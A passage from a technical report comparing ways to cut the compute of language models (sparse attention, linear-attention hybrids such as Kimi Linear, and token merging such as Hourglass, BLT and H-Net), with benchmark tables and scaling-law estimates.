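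DeepSeek switched V4 to sparse attention during the main pretraining run, whereas it switched V3.2 afterwards. It kept full attention for longer in V4 Pro than in V4 Flash.

### MoBA

Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is simpler than either DeepSeek design. It divides the sequence into blocks, averages the keys in each one, and compares the current token's query with each average. The token then attends to all tokens in the best-matching blocks. Choosing blocks this way requires no extra parameters. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient model designs, notes that a MoBA model can switch between sparse and full attention.

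Averaging can cause the layer to miss a relevant token, because a single token hardly changes the average of a large block. In *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy depends on how well the layer separates relevant blocks from irrelevant ones. Smaller blocks helped, as did mixing each key with its neighbours before averaging. With these changes, models trained from scratch matched full attention. Small blocks run slowly on graphics chips with standard software, so Xiao and colleagues wrote new code to make them practical.

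### Does a model have to learn with sparse attention from the start?

Yuan and colleagues argue that adding sparse attention only after training should hurt a model's performance, because the model was trained to use all the tokens. They cite a finding that the top 20% of tokens receive only about 70% of the attention. In their LongBench comparison, they applied four sparse methods to a model trained with full attention, each with a budget of 2,560 tokens. Three practical methods scored between 30.3 and 39.2, compared with 43.7 for full attention. The fourth method scored 42.3. It computed all the attention scores and kept the exact best tokens, which saves almost no computation but shows how well a perfect selector would do. Most of the loss in the practical methods therefore came from poor selection rather than from using fewer tokens.

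Shen and colleagues tested both sides with models of about a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 8K. They describe two problems:

- A model trained only with full attention spreads some weight over many tokens. When it switches to sparse attention, it loses the information from all the tokens outside the selection. They proved that the resulting error in a layer's output is at most proportional to the attention weight on the dropped tokens.
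- A model trained only with sparse attention learns less from each step, because the keys of dropped tokens receive no correction. It also gets less practice at giving irrelevant tokens a low weight, since the selection has already removed many of them.

Their own method, SSA (short for Sparse Sparse Attention), mixes the two. Each training step uses either full or sparse attention, with equal probability. Every layer also computes the other kind on the side, and an extra penalty pulls the two outputs towards each other. This teaches full attention to concentrate on fewer tokens, so that the model loses less when it drops the rest. The results for perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, were:

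| Training method | Using full attention | Using 256 selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 15.13 | 17.05 |
| Sparse attention only (MoBA) | 16.68 | 16.54 |
| SSA | 15.28 | 15.96 |

The full-attention model gets much worse when it switches to sparse attention, and the sparse-only model is mediocre with either kind. On four tests of common sense and basic science, the full-attention model averaged 59.6 and the MoBA model 58.7, even when both used 256 tokens. SSA scored 60.3. However, these tests use short texts, so they provide little evidence about performance on long documents.

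Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, make the strongest case for converting a finished model. They argue that models trained with full attention are already sparse inside, and that a developer only has to find out where. Their method, RTPurbo, has four steps:

1. Put the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document, and measure how much attention each head pays from the second copy to the first. The top 15% of heads count as retrieval heads, which look up distant information.
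2. Restrict all other heads to the last 8,192 tokens and the first four.
3. Train a small scorer for each retrieval head, which compares tokens using only 16 numbers. During generation, the head keeps as many tokens as it needs to cover 90% of the estimated attention weight.
4. Train the whole model briefly to reproduce the original model's predictions while using sparse attention.

The two training stages took about 600 steps each and together used roughly 210 million tokens, over 4,000 times fewer than DeepSeek needed for V3.2. On RULER, a set of retrieval and counting tasks in long texts, a converted Qwen3 model scored 85.5 at 64K tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original.

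RTPurbo is less sparse than DeepSeek's designs, which probably explains part of the difference in training. Its retrieval heads keep full attention while the model reads a prompt and become sparse only when it generates text. RazorAttention, an older method that divides heads the same way but requires no training, also scored 85.1 on the RULER test, so most of the accuracy on that test seems to come from finding the right heads. RTPurbo's extra training lets those heads skip tokens during generation. Zhou and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, and they note that the method may work less well where heads are less specialised.

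A model can apparently learn sparse attention late in training, at least if the sparsity is moderate. DeepSeek trained NSA with sparse attention from the beginning, converted V3.2 to it after initial training, and started V4 with full attention before switching. Nobody has compared these approaches at large scale with the same data and the same number of selected tokens.

### Savings in training and savings in use

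A late conversion saves no pretraining compute, because the developer still completes a full-attention run first. RTPurbo's conversion adds very little training, but V3.2's added almost a trillion tokens. A measure based only on pretraining compute would therefore show DSA in V3.2 as a small loss of efficiency, even though it made long inputs much cheaper to process and DeepSeek cut its prices when it introduced the design. SSA also makes training about 17% more expensive with 8K sequences, but it makes attention about twice as fast at inference with 128K sequences.

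RTPurbo's largest speedup is for reading prompts. At a million tokens, attention was 9.36 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, and at 32K it was 2.83 times as fast. During generation, the speedup was about 2.0 times at a million tokens. These timings are for a single attention layer, so a whole model gains less. The 9.36-fold speedup also exceeds the reduction in operations for an average layer, which is only about sixfold if 15% of the heads still compare all tokens. The difference may come from faster software, or from timing a layer with fewer retrieval heads than average, since these heads are concentrated in the later layers.

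Reinforcement learning is part of training, but it resembles use because the model spends much of it generating text. DeepSeek used sparse attention for all of V3.2's post-training, whose budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Converting a model to sparse attention can therefore still save some training compute if the conversion comes before reinforcement learning.

Sparse attention saves much pretraining compute only if the model uses it for most of the run and on long sequences, because it can save little at the usual short lengths. In V4-Flash, which DeepSeek trained with sparse attention, an average layer working on a 65,536-token sequence spends about 0.13 billion operations per token on attention between tokens in the forward pass, and about 0.6 billion on everything else. Uncompressed full attention with the same heads would raise the attention figure to 4.3 billion. DeepSeek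 would hardly have trained on trillions of tokens at this length with full attention and the same heads, so the main benefit was probably longer training sequences rather than less compute.

### Where sparse attention fails

A fixed token budget is larger than necessary in some cases and too small in others, because the number of tokens a model needs varies widely. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a head retrieving a single fact put 96.6% of its weight on two tokens. In another, a head processing text about the Galápagos needed about 8,000 tokens to reach 90% of the weight, and the 4,096 tokens with the most weight covered only about 75%. The number also varies between heads: with 64K tokens of context, one retrieval head needed 21 tokens to reach 90%, and another needed 24,621.

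Zhou and colleagues measured the losses on two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, testing the coding model on RULER and the reasoning model on AIME. They compared RTPurbo with several earlier methods, including Quest, which selects blocks for each query, and SnapKV, which keeps the cached tokens that recent text has attended to. They also tested a version of RTPurbo with a fixed budget of 4,096 tokens.

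| Method | RULER at 64K, average | RULER at 64K, finding one planted fact among similar ones | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 86.2 | 99.7 | 86.7 |
| Quest | 70.6 | 78.9 | 46.7 |
| SnapKV | 75.8 | 94.0 | 43.3 |
| RTPurbo, fixed budget | 70.5 | 50.7 | 80.0 |
| RTPurbo, variable budget | 85.5 | 98.6 | 86.7 |

On AIME, the model solved about half as many problems with Quest or SnapKV as without them, which is a concern for reasoning models. AIME questions are under 300 tokens long, but the answers run to as many as 32,000, and an early step may matter again much later. Both methods did far less damage on most subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with shorter answers, so testing only general knowledge may not reveal the problem.

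A fixed budget does not always cause such losses. V3.2 always selects 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek reported no comparable damage, perhaps because the model had almost a trillion tokens of training to adapt to the limit. *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports only a small benefit from a variable budget in MoBA models. Replacing the fixed number of blocks with a threshold raised the average RULER score from 74.4 to 75.3 when both versions kept about the same amount of text.

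Models that can attend to only a few tokens can fail badly at retrieval, even after sparse training. Shen and colleagues gave small models further training at a context length of 32K tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. A model trained and tested with full attention found it 93.2% of the time at 32K. When the models could attend to only about 1,024 selected tokens, none of the four training methods compared, including NSA and SSA, reached 10% at that length. At 8K, SSA did best with 55.6%, compared with 100% for full attention. NSA had found every hidden fact at 64K in Yuan and colleagues' own test, but that model was far larger and attended to several times as many entries.

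Reducing the scorer too far can also hurt performance. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with a reduced version of its scorer, the indexer, which remains quadratic in sequence length. At an eighth of the original, there was no clear loss on any of three long-text benchmarks. At a thirty-second, the score fell by 8.6 points on RULER and by 29.8 on LongBench v2, a harder successor to LongBench. Distillation reduced the LongBench v2 loss to 5.2 points, but the RULER loss only to 6.4.

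## Linear attention and hybrid models

With sparse attention, a model compares fewer tokens but still has to store all of them, because any of them may be relevant to a later token. Linear attention replaces this growing store with a fixed-size memory. The layer mixes each new token into the memory without keeping a separate record of it, so the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth. But the layer can no longer look up a particular earlier token exactly, so most developers who use linear attention keep ordinary attention in a minority of layers.

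### One table in place of the cache

In each head, ordinary attention turns the scores q·k between queries and keys into weights with an exponential and a division, then uses them to mix the values v. The simplest form of linear attention uses the raw score as the weight, so the output for token t is the sum of (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ over all tokens i up to t. Each term can also be written as (kᵢvᵢᵀ)ᵀqₜ, where kᵢvᵢᵀ is a table with every number of the key multiplied by every number of the value. This table does not depend on the query, so the layer can add up the tables as tokens arrive:

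Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

S is the memory and o is the output. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, gives an example in which keys and values have 128 numbers each, so S holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 running sums, however long the text is. Ordinary attention does not allow this shortcut, because the exponential and the division make each weight depend on a particular query.

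Writing a token into the table takes about 2h² operations for a head of width h, and reading from it takes another 2h². For a layer of width d and a sequence of L tokens, the total is 4Lhd, which grows in proportion to L. Sparse attention would take the same number if each token attended to h tokens. With heads of width 128 and a sequence of 131,072 tokens, linear attention takes 512 times fewer operations than full attention, which takes 2L²d.

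### Why exact recall suffers, and the gated delta rule

At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can all be at right angles to one another. When a text has more than 128 keys, some overlap, and a query that matches one key also picks up part of the values stored under others. The example below uses keys of two numbers and values of one. The delta rule, in the last column, first reads what the memory returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value.

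| Key | Value stored | Simple rule returns | Delta rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 11 | 7.76 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 11 | 6.68 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 15.4 | 10 |

Before the third write, the memory returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 for the new key, so the delta rule adds only 4.6. The newest value is now exact, and the older ones are less distorted but still wrong.

The gated delta rule also lets old information fade. For each token, the layer multiplies the whole table by a number α between 0 and 1, looks up what the faded table returns for the new key, and writes a fraction β of the difference:

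Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The layer computes α and β from the current token, so it can learn to clear the memory when the topic changes. Gated DeltaNet, which introduced this rule, uses one α per head. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, uses a separate α for each row of the table, so a head can keep some information for a whole document and drop the rest within a few tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet if all the α values in a head are equal. The finer control seems to help, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

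State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size memory forward, but their designers started from equations for systems that change over time. Mamba-2's update is close to that of linear attention with fading and no delta rule. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained tiny two-layer models to repeat random sequences backwards, recall the values for given keys, and track the contents of 64 stacks. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks, and KDA was the most accurate of the three designs tested as sequences grew to 2,048 tokens.

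Updating the table one token at a time would make training slow, because graphics chips are much faster at multiplying large tables than at running long chains of small steps. Software therefore processes tokens in blocks and updates the table once per block. Moonshot's code uses blocks of 16 tokens, which reduces a million sequential steps to 62,500 without changing the result.

### Kimi Linear

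A hybrid model combines linear-attention layers, which have a fixed-size memory, with full-attention layers, which can look up individual tokens. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the full-attention layers do the lookup, while the linear layers help build the query that determines what to look for.

Kimi Linear, Moonshot's test of this design, has 48 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. Three KDA layers alternate with one full-attention layer. Zhang and colleagues chose the ratio by training small models with the same compute and measuring their perplexity on separate text:

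| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Only a quarter of the layers need a key-value cache, so the cache shrinks by up to 75%. With a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear generates a token in 1.84 milliseconds, about six times as fast as the same model with full attention in every layer, which takes 11.48. Much of this speedup comes from using the freed memory to serve more requests at once. With a single request, Kimi Linear is only 2.2 times as fast. It processes a million-token prompt 2.9 times as fast, but prompts of 4K to 16K tokens take about as long as with full attention.

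Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. codepointer calculates that the KDA layers' fixed memory takes up about 222 mebibytes per request from the first token, so the hybrid uses less memory than full attention only above roughly 2,900 tokens. Based on the same figures, the hybrid needs about 29 gigabytes at a million tokens, compared with 112 for full attention.

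### A compute-equivalent gain of 1.16

For training costs, the most important result is a comparison of scaling laws. Zhang and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models of five sizes, using 653 million to 1.7 billion parameters per token and 38.8 to 128 billion training tokens. All the sequences were 4,096 tokens long. With compute C measured in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (a petaFLOP per second for a day), they fitted these curves:

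- Full attention: loss = 2.3092 × C^−0.0536
- Kimi Linear: loss = 2.2879 × C^−0.0527

They put the compute-equivalent gain at about 1.16×. At the same compute, the loss is only about 0.017 lower. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, algorithms as a whole improve by 1.16× in less than two months.

The comparison was probably somewhat unfair to Kimi Linear, because Zhang and colleagues searched for the best training settings for full attention and then used the same settings for the hybrid. Removing the gate on the output of the hybrid's KDA layers raised its perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67, still well below the 5.77 of full attention. This matters because gating alone may explain why Native Sparse Attention did so well. A gate might, however, have helped the full-attention model more than it helped the hybrid.

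It is much less clear whether the gain lasts at larger scale. The exponent for Kimi Linear is slightly smaller, so the curves approach each other as compute grows. With compute estimated as 6ND, the curves imply a gain of 1.18× for the smallest models and 1.14× for the largest. They would meet at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 2,000 times the compute of the largest run. Five model sizes are too few to locate that crossing point reliably, but they give no reason to expect the gain to grow.

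The gain may also be smaller in wider models. If the full-attention heads are 128 wide, comparing tokens adds roughly a fifth to the operations in models this small. If the compute totals include those operations, part of the 1.16× comes from skipping comparisons, and that part would shrink in wider models at the same sequence length.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the 48-billion-parameter model and a full-attention version on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, which took almost 20 times as much compute as the largest run behind the curves. The hybrid was still ahead on most tests:

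| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER at 128K tokens | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

It also improved faster than the full-attention model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its results on LongBench v2 and Frames are less encouraging. Both tests require reasoning over long texts, whereas much of RULER tests retrieval. The differences are small and could be noise, but another Chinese company, MiniMax, had trouble with similar tasks.

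### MiniMax goes back to full attention

MiniMax built MiniMax-Text-01 as a hybrid of full attention and Lightning Attention, an earlier form of linear attention. For its October 2025 model, M2, it returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained the change in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a post on behalf of Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining.

During development, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on four standard tests: MMLU, BBH (a set of reasoning puzzles), MATH and LongBench. Smaller hybrids had also matched full attention. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax then developed a test for this weakness that took less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the company didn't know whether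 the new test would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Testing harder tasks also takes far more compute, because small differences between models are difficult to tell from chance.

Other problems were practical:

- Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors than full attention, and the company had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning for its M1 model.
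- Many linear designs spend much of their time moving data, even in training, so they leave much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but existing software fell short of that.
- Services save a lot of computation by reusing stored results when requests start with the same text. This is harder with a memory that mixes all tokens together.

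MiniMax also tried to convert a partly trained model to a hybrid in which some attention covered only nearby tokens. Performance fell noticeably as the context grew. The company's explanation was that the attention heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. It thought finding all these heads to spare them was nearly impossible, but Zhou and colleagues later had good results by measuring which heads retrieve.

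The post gives no scores, so the size of the reasoning deficit is unclear, and it concerns an older linear layer than KDA. Still, the post is a good reason not to apply the 1.16× to a frontier training run without further evidence. Loss and standard benchmarks can both miss a specific weakness, and MiniMax warns that changing the training data can reverse an experiment's result.

### What leading open models used in 2026

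Moonshot scaled its design up anyway. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as essentially Kimi Linear at almost 60 times the size. At the time, K3 scored 57.1 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's capability index, well ahead of the next open model, GLM-5.2, at 51.1. A hybrid can therefore compete near the frontier, including on long coding tasks, though it is unknown how much the attention design contributed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor K2, but that figure covers all the changes to architecture, training and data. Moonshot also wrote software to reuse stored results with KDA, and says that over 90% of the input in coding work now comes from such a cache.

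MiniMax chose sparse attention for its next model, M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) cites company figures of a 9.7-fold speedup in reading a million-token prompt and a 15.6-fold speedup in generation.

The other leading developers are divided as well, as the models' own reports and Raschka's overviews show:

| Model | Linear or state-space layers? | Other attention |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes, KDA | Full |
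| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, KDA | Sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes, KDA | Sparse |
| Qwen3.5 | Yes | Full |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes, Mamba | Full |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No | Sparse, over compressed tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | No | Sparse |
| Tencent Hy4-preview | No | Sparse |
| MiniMax M3 | No | Sparse |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | No | Some layers local, others global |

Hybrids are common but not standard. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 model releases and separately compared 11 leading open models. They found no convergence on one design, but the ability to look up individual tokens persisted among the strongest models. Some developers now combine linear and sparse attention. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, Moonshot kept all 69 KDA layers and replaced the 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

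## Merging tokens into shorter sequences

Merging tokens reduces all of a layer's computation, whereas sparse and linear attention reduce only the comparisons between tokens, so they can save little at the usual pretraining lengths. If a model combines every k neighbouring tokens into one, its inner layers process a sequence k times shorter. The feed-forward networks and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values then need k times fewer operations, and attention between tokens needs k² times fewer.

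A model with 24 layers might keep 4 at full length and run the other 20 on groups of four tokens. If we ignore attention between tokens, each of those 20 layers needs a quarter of the computation, so the model does 4 + 20/4 = 9 layers' worth instead of 24, a reduction by a factor of about 2.7. With attention included, the factor for a standard model of width 4,096 is about 2.75 at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens and rises to 3.8 at 131,072. The factor can't exceed six, however many tokens the model merges, because 4 of the 24 layers still run at full length.

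The 2.7× is a compute-equivalent gain only if the loss stays the same. If merging raises the loss, the gain is smaller.

### Tokenization already merges

Computers store text as bytes, and an English letter takes one byte. Most language models group bytes into tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has 128,000 entries, averages about 4.57 bytes per token on English text, so it produces sequences about 4.57 times shorter than the same text in bytes. The merges are fixed before training and don't depend on how hard a passage is to predict.

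This fixed merging saves a lot of compute. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on ordinary tokens reached a lower loss than byte models at the same training compute. With the same number of parameters, the byte models did better, but they perform more operations on each piece of text.

Enlarging the vocabulary soon stops helping. *ConceptMoE* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a vocabulary 100 times larger shortened the text by a factor of only 1.3. Further shortening has to happen inside the network. A merging method that starts from bytes saves a developer anything only if it beats a model with a good tokenizer, because a gain over another byte model only recovers what tokenization already provides.

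### Hourglass

The idea of shrinking a sequence and expanding it again comes from image processing, where a network called U-Net did this with pictures in 2015. Funnel-Transformer (2020) shortened text inside a Transformer, but for classifying texts, where the model has the whole text from the start. Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models*, adapted the idea to models that generate text. Their design, Hourglass, works as follows:

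1. A few full-length layers process every token.
2. The model shifts the sequence k − 1 places to the right and combines each group of k neighbouring vectors into one, for example by averaging them.
3. The inner layers process the shortened sequence.
4. Upsampling turns each group's vector back into k vectors. The simplest way is to copy it k times. The best version uses attention, so that each token can draw on whichever group vectors are relevant to it.
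5. A skip connection adds the vectors from before the shortening, which still contain the details of each token.
6. A few more full-length layers process the result and predict the next tokens.

The shift in the second step keeps the model from seeing the tokens it has to predict. Every language model already shifts its input by one place, so that it predicts each token only from earlier ones. With groups of three this is not enough, because one group vector helps to predict three tokens. Suppose the text is A # A B # B. After a shift of one, the first group contains a blank, A and #. The model would use this group to predict A # A, so it would already have two of the three answers. Shifting by two more places leaves the first group blank, and the second group, which helps to predict B # B, contains only A # A. Nawrot and colleagues proved that any smaller shift leaks information. A model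 trained with such a leak would have a very low loss but be unable to generate text, because the tokens it relies on would not exist yet.

Because of the shift, the inner layers lack information about the most recent tokens, so the full-length layers have to supply it. On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, a model with no full-length layers had a loss of 1.460 bits per character. With two full-length layers before the shortening and two after, the loss fell to 1.128.

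The same benchmark gives a fairly direct measure of the saving:

| Model | Loss (bits per character) | Training steps per second | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary layers | 1.115 | 0.47 | 8.1 |
| 14 ordinary layers | 1.102 | 0.40 | 9.4 |
| Hourglass: 4 full-length layers, 16 on groups of three | 1.096 | 0.71 | 5.9 |

Hourglass reached a lower loss than the 14-layer model and trained 1.8 times as fast. Counting layers as in the example above gives a speedup of 14 / (4 + 16/3) = 1.5, and the reduced compute for attention on shorter sequences probably explains most of the rest. The loss curves of the two designs had similar slopes, so the gain did not visibly change with compute, although the models in the table had at most 75 million parameters.

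A larger Hourglass with 146 million parameters scored 0.98 on the test portion, compared with 0.99 for an ordinary model with 277 million. Rival designs had already reached 0.95. Hourglass also generated images one colour value at a time. On 32 × 32 pixel images, it set a record for Transformers of this type, with 3.74 bits per value against 3.76. On 64 × 64 images, it scored 3.44, the same as the sparse attention of Child and colleagues and slightly worse than two later methods.

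All the text models in these tests read bytes, so the 1.8× is not a saving over a model with a tokenizer.

### Cutting where the next byte is hard to predict

Fixed-length groups cut words at arbitrary places and use the same amount of computation on easy and difficult text. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) lets the length of each group depend on the content. A small byte model with 100 million parameters, trained before the main model, measures the uncertainty about each next byte. A new group, or patch, begins wherever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", for example, the M of "Mozart" is hard to predict and so starts a new patch, while the letters after it are easy to predict.

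The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) has a small encoder that turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, a large Transformer that processes the patches, and a small decoder that predicts the individual bytes. Raising the threshold makes the patches longer and reduces the compute needed to run the model.

In the largest comparison, Pagnoni and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same compute on about 4.5 trillion bytes. BLT averaged 61.1 on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and programming, compared with 60.0 for the model with Llama 3's tokenizer. BLT's patches averaged 4.5 bytes, about as long as ordinary tokens. Part of BLT's lead may come from a lower threshold at test time, which made the large Transformer run more often. BLT therefore roughly matched ordinary tokenization at this scale and did not save much training compute.

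BLT saves more compute at inference than in training. With patches of 8 bytes, it needs nearly 50% fewer operations to process a text, and its loss was between those of models with Llama 2's and Llama 3's tokenizers. A developer can also use the saved compute for a larger model that runs less often. When the models were matched to the inference compute of a 3.6-billion-parameter model with Llama 2's tokenizer, BLT overtook the tokenized models after training on about a trillion bytes, 2.5 times the compute-optimal amount of data. Many developers already train on far more data than that.

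### Learning where to cut

BLT's small byte model never learns whether its cuts help the large one. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train the cuts together with everything else. Their model, H-Net, compares the encoder's vector at each position with the one before it and computes

p = ½ × (1 − similarity)

The similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the model makes a cut wherever p is at least 0.5, which tends to be where the content changes. Like the choice of tokens in sparse attention, a cut is a yes-or-no decision and provides no gradient for training. To provide one, H-Net blends uncertain groups with their predecessors. If the similarity is −0.2, p is 0.6, and the group's output is 60% its own vector and 40% the blended vector of the previous group. The loss then changes smoothly with p, so training can adjust p. A further penalty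 keeps the average group length near a target. Without it, the model might leave every byte unmerged or merge too much.

H-Net can also repeat the process, so that a second stage merges the groups from the first. On English text, the one-stage version split the text mostly at spaces, and the two-stage version formed units like "the backbone" and "such as".

Hwang and colleagues trained every model on the same text, 100 billion ordinary tokens, with about the same number of operations per byte. The largest comparison was with an ordinary Transformer of 1.3 billion parameters:

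| Model | Loss (bits per byte) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, one stage | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, cutting at spaces | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, two stages | 0.715 | 58.2 |

The one-stage H-Net's lead in loss is too small to mean much, especially since the standard bits-per-byte calculation slightly overstates the loss of tokenized models. Learned cuts did no better than a rule that cuts at spaces, although the model using that rule had more parameters. Two stages gave a clear improvement. On Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the two-stage H-Net also did much better than the space rule, reaching 0.703 bits per byte against 0.748, while the ordinary model reached 0.740.

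Results from a smaller two-stage H-Net give a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. The model averaged 55.5 on the seven tests, the same as the 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer, which used 1.6 times as many operations. But its loss was higher, at 0.743 compared with the Transformer's 0.730. Interpolating between the two ordinary models Hwang and colleagues trained gives a gain of only about 1.25× when measured by loss. The H-Net software was also up to twice as slow in training as an ordinary model, which would more than cancel that gain in practice.

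### Larger tests in 2026

Huang and colleagues at ByteDance object that H-Net's comparisons match operations but let the number of parameters vary. The two-stage H-Net in the table has 1.6 billion parameters, 0.3 billion more than the model it is compared with. They match both when testing their own model, ConceptMoE. It starts from ordinary tokens and merges them with a similarity rule like H-Net's, which halves their number at the ratio used in the speed tests. Because ConceptMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, it can use the saved operations to activate more experts per token without adding parameters.

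Versions of ConceptMoE with 12 and 24 billion total parameters scored 0.9 points higher than the ordinary design after language pretraining. Its lead was 2.3 points on long texts and 0.6 on tasks that combine images and text. Huang and colleagues also converted a trained model of 90 billion parameters to ConceptMoE by continuing its training. The converted model used the saved compute to run some layers more than once and gained up to 5.5 points.

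These are the largest controlled tests of merging in language models so far, and the results are encouraging. But a gain of 0.9 points can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain without a curve showing how scores rise with compute. The matching also leaves out attention between tokens, where merging saves the most, so the comparison slightly understates ConceptMoE's advantage. In speed tests on 300-billion-parameter models, merging an average of two tokens into one sped up the reading of long prompts by up to 175% and generation by up to 117%. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) extends the design by training a single model at several merging ratios, so users can choose how much compute to use.

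Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 BLT models of up to about 7 billion parameters, with average patch lengths of 1 to 12 bytes, to find how much merging is best. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the best models used about 60 bytes of text per parameter, whatever the patch length. That is 13 tokens per parameter at 4.57 bytes per token but 7.5 at 8 bytes, so the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the tokenizer. A developer who switches to longer tokens should keep bytes per parameter the same.

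They also found that the best patch length falls as training compute rises. If this continues, merging text into units longer than ordinary tokens may save less in frontier training runs than small experiments suggest. By contrast, Pagnoni and colleagues had found that 8-byte patches did worse than Llama 2's tokenizer at 1 billion parameters but better at the largest size. The later study used a somewhat different version of BLT, and its largest budget, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, was about 300 times smaller than Chinchilla's. The best patch length at frontier scale is therefore uncertain.

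### Merging without retraining

Another approach takes less compute: merging similar tokens in a trained model without retraining it. This has a longer record in image models, which divide a picture into small patches and treat each as a token. ToMe, for example, merges pairs of similar tokens, which makes sense for pictures with large areas of sky or wall.

*LapMerge* (Trędowicz, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) merges a sequence into exactly as many tokens as the user asks for. A scoring component gives each token a weight, and the method cuts the sequence into segments of equal total weight and averages the tokens in each. If four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the user wants two, the first three become one token and the fourth stays separate. The real method spreads each weight smoothly around its position so that the scoring component can learn from the result. Its computation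 grows with the number of input tokens plus the number of output tokens, while many earlier methods compare every input with every output. Trędowicz and colleagues tested it on images and on tasks combining images with text. It would need changes to generate text, because the position of every cut depends on the weights of all tokens, including later ones.

Simple merging rules have worked badly in language models that are already trained. In *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tried averaging neighbouring tokens whose input vectors were similar. This often changed the model's output noticeably, even when the similarity was high. No similarity threshold worked reliably, because a strict one merged almost nothing and a loose one merged too much. Two tokens with similar vectors can affect the layers above differently, and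 the model had not been trained on averaged vectors. H-Net, however, did well with a simple rule, cutting at spaces, when the whole model was trained with it.

Lan and colleagues then trained a small network to replace common phrases of two to four tokens with a single vector, while keeping the language model itself fixed. They used the model's own predictions for the unmerged text as the training target. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this removed 36% of the tokens from Wikipedia text and raised perplexity only from 13.4 to 13.8. On books and web pages, which the small network had not trained on, it removed only about 14%. Merging did more harm to long reasoning. With at least 40% of the tokens merged, a small reasoning model solved 13 of 30 problems from the AIME competition instead of 15, and 32 of 40 from the easier AMC instead of 37. Like a late conversion to sparse attention,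 the method saves no pretraining compute.

### Generation, uneven lengths and lost detail

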